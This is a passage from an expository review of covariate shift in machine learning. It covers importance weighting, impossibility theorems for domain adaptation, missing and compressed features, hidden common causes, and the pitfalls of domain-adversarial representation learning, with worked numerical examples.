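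Storkey's example of a model that needs no weights is the Gaussian process, a flexible method that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Adding an input without its label doesn't change the model's predictions, so the distribution of the inputs doesn't affect them. Giving a training example less weight only makes the model less certain. Storkey shows that another flexible method, the popular classifier called the support vector machine, does depend on how often inputs occur if it is interpreted as a probability model.

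Sugiyama accepted that a sufficiently complex model doesn't need weights for fitting, but replied that someone still has to choose how complex the model should be. A model that is too flexible fits the noise in the data, so one has to compare candidates, including some that are too simple. Ordinary cross-validation misjudges the ones that are too simple under covariate shift, so the weights are needed to rule them out.

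Gretton and his co-authors trained support vector machines on records of 699 breast tumours, after removing training examples in a biased way. One setting of this classifier controls how closely its boundary can fit individual examples. When the setting forced a very smooth boundary, weighting greatly reduced the error, almost to the level of the best setting. With settings in the range that worked best, weighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse. On other datasets, with settings chosen by cross-validation, weighting sometimes helped, often made little difference and sometimes did harm. In some of these tests the bias depended on the label, which violates the covariate shift assumption, but the results were also mixed in tests where the bias depended only on the features.

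Gretton concluded that with plenty of data and careful tuning, the gains from weighting are fairly small. He added that people often have good reasons, such as a small sample or the need to interpret the result, to choose a simpler model than the data would support, and that weighting can then help more. Shimodaira made a similar point about his later work on evolutionary trees, where the models are always considerably wrong for the amount of DNA data available, but researchers keep them because they want to interpret the parameters.

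The disagreement in this exchange was about how often one has a model that is close enough to the truth, not about the theorems. Storkey's argument is persuasive for fitting but does not address Sugiyama's. Whether unweighted cross-validation picks the wrong model depends on whether the shift changes the ranking of the candidates. The ranking changes in the example of the line and the curve, but in one test on the tumour data, Gretton and co-authors found the same best kernel width with and without weights. Even when the ranking stays the same, the unweighted error rate estimates the error for the wrong population.

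### Flexible models and neural networks

Modern models are far more flexible than those of 2009, which seems to favour Storkey. Shimodaira had shown that, when the model is correct and the sample is large, no weighted fit does better than the unweighted one. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) strengthen this result in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They prove that, for correct models, no method of any kind has a better worst-case guarantee than the unweighted fit, up to a constant factor. Their proof holds for finite samples and doesn't require an upper limit on the ratio.

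Their error bound depends on how much information about the parameters an average input from each population provides. For the model y = bx with noise, this information is proportional to the average of x², which is 2.7 in training and 6.7 in the target. If the model is correct, an unweighted fit to 100 training examples therefore predicts the target about as well as a fit to 40 labelled target examples. With the full weights, the fit to the same 100 training examples predicts only about as well as a fit to 20 labelled target examples.

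Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly important because large models are expressive enough to represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs, at least approximately. They don't measure whether this is so. Their main theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters, conditions that large neural networks don't usually meet. For misspecified models, they find that the weighted fit is optimal in certain worst cases.

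Weights can still help when a flexible model contains the truth. Ge and colleagues discuss 2023 work by Ma and co-authors on kernel regression, which can fit a very wide range of smooth curves. If the ratio q(x)/p(x) is bounded, an unweighted fit with a well-chosen penalty on complexity is optimal. If the ratio is unbounded but its square has a finite average, a weighted fit with the largest weights capped is optimal, and an unweighted fit can be provably worse. With limited data, such a model has to smooth over some details, and the weights affect where it does so.

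Reweighting the training data may have no effect on a neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had gone. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded in a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases.

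The effect of the weights fades because these networks can classify every training example correctly, so they don't have to trade one mistake for another as the straight line does. According to earlier theory on simple linear networks, once all the examples are on the right side of the boundary, further training moves the boundary towards the position with the widest margin on both sides. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

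The weights can still matter if training stops early. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), they then act by affecting the margin and the balance between training and target distributions. Byrd and Lipton also found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, while dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, did not. The size of the penalty then determines how strongly the weights act, but the weighting identity gives no way to choose that size. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results.

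Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class in their experiments, which is the correction for label shift. They didn't test weights based on the features, but the effect of those weights should fade too, because the explanation doesn't depend on how an example got its weight. Covariate shift can still harm large networks even when the effect of weighting fades. A network that classifies all its training examples correctly can make many mistakes on new inputs from a region with few training examples, and giving those examples more weight doesn't supply the missing ones.

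## Why the assumption alone does not make learning possible

Even if the covariate shift assumption is true, having labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs does not guarantee that we can learn to predict the target labels. In the closing comments of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David objected that the assumption is "practically vacuous" unless we also restrict the functions that could have produced the labels.

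The assumption constrains labels only at inputs that occur in both populations, and two samples of realistic size may not share a single input. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible inputs. Pairing each of 10,000 training examples with each of 10,000 target examples gives 100 million pairs. If all inputs are equally common, the expected number of pairs with identical features is about 0.09. When no input occurs twice, some fixed function fits any combination of labels in the two samples.

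In Ben-David's example, every training label is 1 and every target label is 0. Suppose someone trains a mushroom classifier in a region where every species is edible, then uses it in a region where every species is poisonous. If the species in the two regions look different, one fixed function from appearance to edibility covers both regions, so the assumption holds exactly. A model trained only on edible mushrooms will still be wrong about every mushroom in the second region.

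Ben-David added that the assumption becomes informative once we restrict the possible functions, for instance to those that a linear function approximates well. Labels in one region then limit what the labels in another region can be.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this objection into theorems. Domain adaptation here means learning from labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs. Earlier work had identified two quantities that matter for a model family H when there are two possible labels:

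D = the largest value of |Pr_p(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Pr_q(h(x) ≠ h′(x))| over all pairs h, h′ in H,

J = the smallest value of R_p(h) + R_q(h) over all h in H.

D measures the difference between the two feature distributions by how much it can change the rate at which two classifiers in the family disagree. If D is 0.02, two classifiers that disagree on 10% of training inputs disagree on between 8% and 12% of target inputs. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D. J is small if a single classifier in the family does well on both populations. Estimating J usually takes some target labels, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020).

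Together these quantities limit the target error of every classifier in the family, a result that Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states as

R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + D + J.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than in training. In training they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_p(h) + R_p(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. If D and J are both small, a classifier that does well in training also does well on the target. The proof does not require the covariate shift assumption.

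Ben-David and his co-authors asked whether covariate shift could replace either condition, and proved that it can't. Their theorem for the case where the feature distributions are similar applies to any family whose complexity is small compared with the number of possible inputs. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled training distribution p and a target feature distribution q(x) such that, for every learning method and all sample sizes, some labelling function f satisfies three conditions:

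- D ≤ ε;
- the covariate shift assumption holds when f labels the target inputs;
- with probability at least 1/2, the method's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

The companion theorem replaces the condition D ≤ ε with J ≤ ε and applies to threshold classifiers and many richer families. In both cases, the method may do no better than a coin toss on the target.

For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. Training inputs are drawn uniformly from the odd numbers, and target inputs uniformly from the even numbers. Every training label is 0. The family consists of thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 at or above it. Any two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, and the counts of odd and even numbers in such a run differ by at most one, so D is only 1/1,000.

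Two possible labelling functions both assign 0 to the odd numbers, but one assigns 1 to the even numbers and the other assigns 0. Both satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and they produce exactly the same data because the target inputs, which are all even, come without labels. Each prediction on a target input is right under one function and wrong under the other, so any classifier's target errors under the two functions add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For any method, therefore, there is one of the two functions under which the target error is 1/2 or more at least half the time.

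Most people would dismiss a function that alternates between 0 and 1 as absurd because they assume that similar inputs tend to have the same label, but covariate shift does not include that assumption.

The example also lacks overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in training makes little difference. If one training example in a million is an even number, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. For any given pair of populations, a large enough sample would contain enough of these rare inputs to learn from, but no single sample size is enough for all pairs, because the probability can always be smaller.

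### The same data can favour opposite methods

A similar construction shows that weighting can be the best or the worst choice for the same data. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Training and target inputs alternate there without coinciding, like odd and even numbers, so a fixed function can match the training labels and still give the target inputs either label.

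The threshold with the fewest training mistakes has its cut-off at 0.7. It is wrong on 10% of training examples and predicts 0 for every target input. Weighting the training sample to resemble the target sample leaves only the examples above 0.9, which are all labelled 1. The cut-off then moves to 1, so the threshold predicts 1 for every target input.

| | Target error if the target labels are 1 | Target error if the target labels are 0 |
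|---|---|---|
| Unweighted threshold | 100% | 0% |
| Weighted threshold | 0% | 100% |

J is at most 0.2 in both cases, and making the regions narrower brings it as close to zero as we like. D is about 0.9, which makes the bound too large to guarantee a low error. The example doesn't contradict the weighting identity, because the identity requires overlap and the example has none. But in practice an analyst estimates weights by comparing how many inputs of each kind fall in a region, and can't tell from those counts that no input of one kind coincides with an input of the other.

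Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other conditions and "becomes redundant" when both hold. That is correct for guarantees based on D and J, but requiring a small D is strict. The requirement fails whenever the target inputs are concentrated in a small region of the training data, which is the situation weighting was designed for. If the weights are limited, the covariate shift assumption does help.

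### Sample sizes under stronger assumptions

Even with good overlap, learning can require an enormous amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, considered a seemingly trivial problem in which the covariate shift assumption holds, no importance weight exceeds 2, and D is zero. The family contains only two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would be enough to identify it.

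Without that example, m labelled training examples and n unlabelled target inputs cannot guarantee a target error of at most ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, unless

m + n ≥ √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N),

where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below 1/2. With 40 yes-or-no features and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 810,000 examples. With 100 such features it is about 870 trillion.

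A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all N inputs are equally common in training, and a random half of them have label 1 while the rest have label 0. The target population contains only one of the halves, so the weights are 2 on that half and 0 on the other. The learner cannot tell which half it is until a target input matches a training example. The expected number of matches is m·n/N, which is below 1/4 when m + n is below √N.

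The weights in this case are small, but we can't estimate them from samples of ordinary size. Urner concludes in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013) that weighting methods in general need unrealistically large samples.

Requiring the labels to vary smoothly doesn't remove the problem when there are many features. Suppose each of d features runs from 0 to 1, and inputs with opposite labels are always at least 1/K apart. The same lower bound then applies with (K + 1)^d in place of N. With 20 features and K = 3, (K + 1)^d is 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰, so the minimum is again about 810,000.

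Most of these examples can be unlabelled, which usually makes them cheaper. Ben-David and Urner give a method that discards every training example with no target input nearby, then picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on those that remain. In the two-halves case, if "nearby" means identical, only examples from the correct half are left. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on the complexity of the family, as in ordinary learning, and on the limit on the weights. But the guarantee for a finite set of inputs requires more unlabelled target examples than there are possible inputs, which for 40 yes-or-no features is over a trillion.

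### What bounded weights and smooth labels provide

The positive results add a restriction that links the training labels to the target labels. If no weight exceeds W, the weighting identity immediately gives

R_q(h) ≤ W · R_p(h),

because each training mistake counts at most W times on the target. With W = 2, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of training cases is wrong on at most 2% of target cases, without any target data or weighting. This result does need the covariate shift assumption, since otherwise a classifier could be right about an input in training and wrong about the same input in the target.

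Ben-David (the 2012 slides) points out that the bound may be uninformative if the lowest achievable training error is well above zero. If noisy labels keep that error at 30%, W = 2 gives a bound of 60%, which is worse than guessing. In the two-halves example, both classifiers are wrong on half the training data, so the bound is 100%. It is therefore enough here to know that the family contains a perfect classifier for the training population. If it is only known to contain one for the target population, learning requires the enormous sample sizes above.

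*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) argues that many seemingly very different measures of how closely two populations are related share the idea that transfer is easy to the extent that a low training error implies a low target error.

Smooth labels lead to a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the probability of label 1 rarely changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. According to Ben-David's slides, the expected target error with m training examples is then at most

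2R* + φ(K) + 4K · √d · W · m^(−1/(d+1)).

Here R* is the lowest achievable target error and φ(K) is the share of inputs where the probability changes faster than K allows. W limits the ratio for regions of inputs instead of single inputs, so training and target inputs no longer have to coincide. The probability may change faster than K allows at some inputs, because requiring smoothness everywhere would mean the two labels form well-separated clusters, which Ben-David calls unrealistically optimistic.

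The last term shrinks slowly when there are many features. Halving it takes 64 (2⁶) times as much data with five features and about two million (2²¹) times as much with 20. The guarantee is therefore most useful when there are few features, or when a few of them carry most of the information.

All these lower bounds describe the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object that this gives too much importance to hard but rare problems. They instead assume that each problem, consisting of two feature distributions and a labelling function, is drawn from a known probability distribution, and they consider the average target error. They measure difficulty by the uncertainty, or entropy, about the target labels that remains after seeing the data, and prove that it sets a lower limit on the error of any method.

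In the example of the odd and even numbers, suppose the two labelling functions are equally likely. One bit of uncertainty then remains about each target label, and no method can have an expected error below 50%. If the alternating function instead has a probability of 1%, the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, and always predicting 0 has an expected error of 1%. Unequal probabilities like these are probably closer to how practitioners think. But learning now depends on assuming these probabilities, and the data in this example can't show whether they are right.

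### More features, less overlap

Each added feature makes it harder to keep the weights bounded. Suppose each of d features has an independent 2% chance of taking a value in the target that never occurs in training, such as a new drug or a new type of scanner. The chance that a target case contains no new value is then 0.98^d. Weights can grow with d even when every value occurs in both populations. If d independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" 50% of the time in training and 60% in the target, a case with "yes" on all of them has a weight of 1.2^d.

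| Number of features | Target cases with no new value | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 82% | 6.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 9,100 |
| 100 | 13% | 83 million |

With ten features, a training error of 1% still guarantees a target error of at most 6.2%, but with 50 the bound guarantees nothing. Real features are often correlated, which can slow the growth of the largest weight, but adding features can never lower that weight. The weight for a coarse description, such as age alone, is an average of the weights for the finer descriptions under it, such as age and blood pressure together, so at least one of the finer weights is at least as large as the coarse one. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), training data typically do not cover the target population in the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning.

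Researchers who study treatment effects have the same difficulty. To estimate how treated patients would have done without treatment, they use the outcomes of untreated patients with the same features. They must assume that, given those features, the outcome without treatment has the same distribution in both groups. This is the covariate shift assumption, with untreated patients as the training population and treated patients as the target. They also need overlap, meaning that no combination of features makes treatment certain or impossible.

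*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) studies strict overlap, the assumption that the probability of treatment stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. In several cases, this assumption forces the average difference between the groups' feature means toward zero as the number of features grows. The yes-or-no features above behave the same way. If no weight may exceed 10 and the share of "yes" rises from 50% by the same amount for every feature, the target share can reach 63% with ten features, 51.2% with 100 and 50.1% with 1,000. With many features, strict overlap therefore allows the populations to differ clearly on a few of them, but not on most.

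The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the resulting tradeoff. Adjusting for more features usually makes it more plausible that the treated and untreated groups are comparable, because fewer causes of the outcome are left out. But more features also make it easier to predict who received the treatment, and if that prediction is perfect, the groups don't overlap. For covariate shift, the corresponding warning sign is a classifier that can tell training inputs from target inputs almost without error.

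The lender whose loan officers make exceptions after good but unrecorded interviews faces this choice. Recording the officers' impressions could make the posteriors agree. But applicants with a low score and a poor interview would still never receive a loan, so the lender would have no repayment data for them. Analysts often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping cases that have no counterpart in the other group. Here, that would drop many of the rejected applicants whose risk the model was supposed to predict.

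## Failure through missing features and compressed features

Recording fewer features makes overlap easier but can make the covariate shift assumption false. Two populations may have the same label probabilities given all the relevant features, but different ones when a feature is missing.

### How an unrecorded feature moves the posterior

Let u be a feature that affects the label but is missing from the data. The training posterior is an average over the values of u:

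p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x), summed over all values of u.

The first factor is the probability of the label given both x and u. The second is how common each value of u is among cases with features x. Suppose the first factor is the same in both populations, so that the covariate shift assumption holds for x and u together. The target posterior given x alone is then

q(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) · q(u|x).

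It can differ from p(y|x) if u has a different distribution at the same x.

For example, suppose a model predicts whether people have a job from their age and sex, and nobody has recorded their education. Among 60-year-old women in both regions, 20% of those without a degree have a job, as do 80% of those with one. In the training region 25% of these women have a degree, and in the target region 75% do. The probability that a 60-year-old woman has a job is

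- 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35 in training;
- 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65 in the target.

A degree makes the same difference to a woman's chance of having a job in both regions, but the posterior probability of having a job given only age and sex is 0.3 higher in the target region. A model with a perfect fit to the training region predicts "no job" for all these women, which is wrong for 35% of them in the training region and 65% in the target region.

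When u has two values, the posterior changes by the effect of u times the change in the share of one value, here (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.75 − 0.25). A missing feature therefore leaves the posterior unchanged if it makes no difference to the label once x is known, or if the shares of its values at each x stay the same. When u has more than two values, the changes can also cancel out.

The overall share of u can be misleading. If the target region has more graduates only because it has more young people, and the share of graduates within each age group is the same in both regions, then a model that uses age already accounts for the difference. Conversely, suppose each region has equal numbers of older and younger people, and graduates make up 25% of the older and 75% of the younger people in training, but 75% of the older and 25% of the younger people in the target. Half the people in each region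 have a degree, but the posterior changes in both age groups.

Reweighting by age and sex can't correct this. Every 60-year-old woman in the training data gets the same weight, so the weighted share with a job is still 35%. If the data included education, reweighting would count women with a degree three times as much and those without one a third as much, giving the correct 65%. Unlabelled target data don't reveal the problem either, since the two regions could have the same mix of ages and sexes.

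### Education and English in census data

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created this situation with 2018 census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. They compared the model's errors on the kinds of people found in both states and traced a substantial part of the drop to a change in the posterior. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

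Cai and colleagues knew which feature was missing because they had removed it. Analysts usually have to guess, as Liu, Wang and colleagues did in a case study of Puerto Rico in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained a classifier on 20,000 people from California to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. It used nine features, including education, occupation and working hours. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California. They attributed 89% of this drop to conditional shift, which also accounts for most of the large accuracy drops in their datasets.

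To find the missing feature, Liu and his co-authors fitted a separate income model to each place and looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs usually require good communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers suspected that the missing feature was proficiency in English. The Census Bureau's survey records it, but the research dataset did not include it.

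| | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 81.7% | 71.4% | 10.3 |
| With English proficiency | 81.8% | 79.7% | 2.1 |

The new feature also improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 learning methods tested. In California it made almost no difference, so a developer who chose features by their value on Californian data would have had no reason to include it.

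Liu and colleagues call the case study a "(heuristic) vignette" and suggest only that the posteriors are similar once English is recorded. The result doesn't prove that they agree. Accuracy is a rough measure of agreement, because two posteriors can be far apart and still lead to the same prediction.

English proficiency may also be a proxy for something else. If Californians with poor English tend to earn less, the model learns to predict low incomes for anyone with poor English, including many Puerto Ricans. Those predictions would often be right because incomes are generally lower in Puerto Rico, even if language isn't the reason. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a language barrier.

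The researchers also needed income data from Puerto Rico to find the feature, so someone with only unlabelled target data could not have found it the same way. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota, where a classifier trained in California lost 9.9 points.

Liu and his co-authors suspect that missing features explain why conditional shift is so common in tabular data. An image usually contains most of what is needed to label it, whereas a row in a census table leaves out much about a person. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and proposes adding information about the region as a whole to help account for what is missing. Because this information is the same for everyone in a region, a model needs labelled data from several regions or from the target itself to learn its effect.

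### Hidden common causes

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) analyses which changes in a population alter the posterior. It uses structural causal models, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and independent noise. One case it covers is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences both a feature and the label.

Their example is disease severity. Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, the link between treatment and recovery can change even though doctors make the same decisions and the treatment works as well as before.

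Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. The share of severe cases then rises from 20% to 50%, and nothing else changes.

| | Training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases among all patients | 20% | 50% |
| Severe cases among treated patients | 50% | 80% |
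| Severe cases among untreated patients | 6% | 20% |
| Recovery among treated patients | 70% | 58% |
| Recovery among untreated patients | 78% | 72% |

If treatment is the only recorded feature, the posterior changes for both groups. With c for the hidden cause, Bayes' rule gives

p(c|x) = p(x|c) · p(c) / p(x),

so a change in p(c) generally changes how common each value of c is at a given x. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones in both populations, even though the treatment helps, because doctors mostly treat the sickest patients.

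The share of treated patients also rises, from 32% to 50%. This looks like ordinary covariate shift to an analyst who sees only the features. Reweighting the training data to match the new share predicts that 74% of patients will recover, but only 65% do.

Barboza and colleagues prove that the chance of recovery for a patient of known severity stays fixed if someone assigns the treatment. But the recovery rate if everyone received the treatment is an average over the population, so in this example it falls from 82% to 70% as severe cases become more common.

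A hidden common cause does not break the assumption if it affects the label only through recorded features. If severity influenced recovery only through blood pressure and oxygen level, knowing the severity would not improve a prediction based on both measurements. An unrecorded cause that affects only the label also breaks the assumption if it becomes more or less common. A common cause is more likely to mislead because it also changes the features, which makes reweighting look like the right remedy.

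They also show that the assumption can fail when the data omit a step between a feature and the label. Suppose a drug works through its concentration in the blood, and patients in the target population absorb less of it. The chance of recovery at each concentration stays the same, but the chance at each dose is lower, so the assumption fails if the data contain only the dose.

In their framework, the probability of the label given all its direct causes stays fixed as long as the process that produces the label does. The assumption therefore holds for a set of features that contains every direct cause of the label and none of its effects. This condition is hard to meet, and data on the recorded features alone are not enough to confirm it. In the employment example, the posterior would also move from 0.35 to 0.65 if the share of graduates stayed at 25% and the employment rate among women without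 a degree rose from 20% to 60%. Labelled data on age, sex and employment would look the same in both cases, but recording education would solve the problem only in the original case.

Barboza and his co-authors also simulated data streams in which a hidden common cause changed at intervals. A decision tree's accuracy fell after these changes, although the process that produced the labels stayed the same, and it fell further when the relations between the variables were nonlinear. The simulations show that this mechanism can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in real data.

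### Compressing features has the same effect

A model can also lose information that is in the data. Neural networks turn their inputs into a shorter internal description, called a representation, and predict the label from that. If φ is the function that turns an input x into a representation z, then

p(y|z) = Σ p(y|x) · p(x|z), summed over the inputs x that φ turns into z.

This is the same kind of average as before, but the lost information is now the detail of x that z leaves out. If φ merges inputs with different posteriors, and the target contains them in different proportions than the source, the posterior given z can change even though the posterior given x is fixed.

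Tasche illustrates this with a single feature cut into two categories. Suppose the feature is a test score. In training, 30% of people have a disease. Their scores follow a bell curve centred on 1.5, and everyone else's follow one centred on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In the target population the scores centre on 2.5, but the probability of disease at each score is the same. Averaging that probability over the target scores gives the correct disease rate, about 76%. If a clinic records only whether each score is above 1, the same calculation gives about 60%. This is too low because, among people above the cut-off, those in the target population score higher and are more often ill than those in training. Other cut-offs also give the wrong answer.

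Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state that the assumption carries over to z in general only if φ is invertible, meaning that one can recover x from z. Tasche shows that this is stricter than necessary. It is enough for z to be sufficient, which means that once z is known, the rest of x tells us nothing more about the label:

p(y|z) = p(y|x).

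Tasche proves that when overlap holds, the assumption carries over from x to z for every possible target population if and only if z is sufficient in training. To see why sufficiency is necessary, suppose φ maps two inputs to the same z, one with a label probability of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. If the training population contains both inputs and the target population contains only one, the label probability given z differs between the two populations.

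Every invertible representation is sufficient, but a sufficient representation can be much shorter than the input. With two labels, the posterior probability of one label is sufficient because it merges only inputs with the same posterior, so a single number can replace a hundred features. An insufficient representation can still work for a particular target, for instance if the mix of inputs that map to each z stays the same.

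### Matching feature distributions can misalign the labels

Many domain adaptation methods learn a representation in which training and target inputs look alike. In a domain-adversarial neural network, a classifier is trained to predict from the representation whether an input came from the training or the target data. The network learns a representation that makes this prediction hard but can still be used to predict the training labels.

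Developers often justify these methods with the bound from the previous section, which limits the target error to R_p(h) + D + J. Training lowers the error on the training population, R_p(h), and matching the distributions lowers D. But J, the smallest combined error on both populations, is now taken only over classifiers that use the representation. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting a model family in this way can never reduce J and may increase it. Developers cannot detect this increase without target labels.

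In one example, two features each lie between −1 and 1. The label is 1 whenever the second feature is positive, so the covariate shift assumption holds.

| First feature | Second feature | Label | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | 1 | Training |
| Positive | Negative | 0 | Training |
| Positive | Positive | 1 | Target |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | Target |

Suppose the representation keeps only one of the features. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in the training and target populations, and each predicts the training labels perfectly. A model that keeps the second feature also labels every target input correctly, but a model that keeps the first learns that negative values mean label 1 and gets every target input wrong. There is no way to tell from the labelled training data and the unlabelled target data which feature to keep.

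The two populations in this example don't overlap. If 10% of the training data came from the combinations in the last two rows, the first feature would predict only 90% of the training labels correctly, while the second would still predict all of them. The training labels would then be enough to choose the second feature, but matching the distributions still wouldn't help with the choice. Tasche's result needs overlap because, without it, a representation that is sufficient in training can be useless in the target.

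*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one feature. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A rule that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both populations perfectly.

Now let the representation add 1 to each training input and subtract 1 from each target input. Both sets of inputs then lie evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the inputs with label 1 are now in the upper half for training and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction a classifier makes at a point is therefore right for one population and wrong for the other. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so reducing the training error raises the target error by the same amount.

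This representation is invertible within each population but not on the two combined. The training input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 both become 0.75, although their labels are 1 and 0. A different representation would turn each target input x into 2 − x. The distributions would match just as well, but the labels would also agree, so one classifier could be perfect on both populations. Checking that the distributions match therefore can't tell us whether a representation is the worst possible or the best.

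Matching causes a further problem when the label frequencies differ, as they can under covariate shift. Suppose 70% of training labels are 1 but only 40% of target labels are. If the representation has exactly the same distribution in both populations, any classifier that uses it predicts 1 equally often in both. A classifier that predicts 1 for 70% of training cases must therefore be wrong about at least 30% of target cases. Other classifiers can make fewer target errors, but their error rates in the two populations still add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound that also covers representations whose distributions match only approximately.

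*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that matching the distribution of z within each label is incompatible with matching its overall distribution when the label frequencies differ between the two populations and z still distinguishes the labels. If each label has the same distribution of z in both populations, mixing the labels in different proportions gives different overall distributions.

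The experiments suggest that these problems also occur outside constructed examples. Zhao and his co-authors trained domain-adversarial networks on three digit-image datasets with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, then gradually fell as training continued, while accuracy on the training set kept rising.

Johansson and his co-authors used the same images of digits for both populations, but removed some of the digits from the target. A network trained only on the labelled images should do well, since it has seen every kind of target image. The domain-adversarial network did steadily worse as the label frequencies moved further apart. When they kept its representation and fitted a new classifier to it with target labels, the result was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels. The representation had therefore kept most of the information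 about the labels, but the original classifier did not fit the target.

Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in satellite images, using training images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 onwards. Compared with ordinary training, a domain-adversarial network lost less accuracy from differences in the distribution of the representation, but much more from changes in the class probabilities given the representation. Overall, it did no better than ordinary training on the target images.

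Matching sometimes helps. In a standard test, a network learns from plain images of digits and then reads digits laid over colour photographs. Johansson and his co-authors report that earlier studies reached an accuracy of just over 55% using the plain images alone and over 80% when they also used unlabelled target images. The two sets have similar label frequencies, and the shape of the digit determines the label in both, so a representation that keeps the shape and drops the background is nearly sufficient in both.

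To limit the loss of information, Johansson and his co-authors suggest requiring the network to approximately reconstruct the input from the representation. This brings the representation closer to invertible, but a fully invertible representation can't improve overlap, and improving overlap is a main reason for compressing the features.

A sufficient summary of the features can improve overlap without breaking the assumption, even if its distribution differs between the two populations. Jiao and colleagues, for example, correct for the remaining difference with importance weights. They prove that if the assumption holds for x and the weights are bounded, a summary that is sufficient in training is also sufficient in the target, so one can judge its sufficiency from the training labels. But a summary learned from limited data is rarely exactly sufficient, so their general error bound includes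 a term for the average difference between the training and target posteriors given the summary. Measuring that difference requires target labels.

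## Failure when the outcome drives the features or the sampling

The posterior can change even if the data contain every relevant feature in full detail. This happens when the label influences the features, as a disease influences its symptoms, or when it influences which cases enter the training data.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues gave a reason to expect covariate shift in some problems and label shift in others. They call a prediction problem causal if the features cause the label, and anticausal if the label causes the features. Storkey had already described both cases in 2009, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) credits a 2005 paper by Fawcett and Flach with dividing problems this way. Schölkopf and his colleagues based the distinction on a general principle they call the independence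 of mechanism and input, which is that the process turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how common each value of the cause is.

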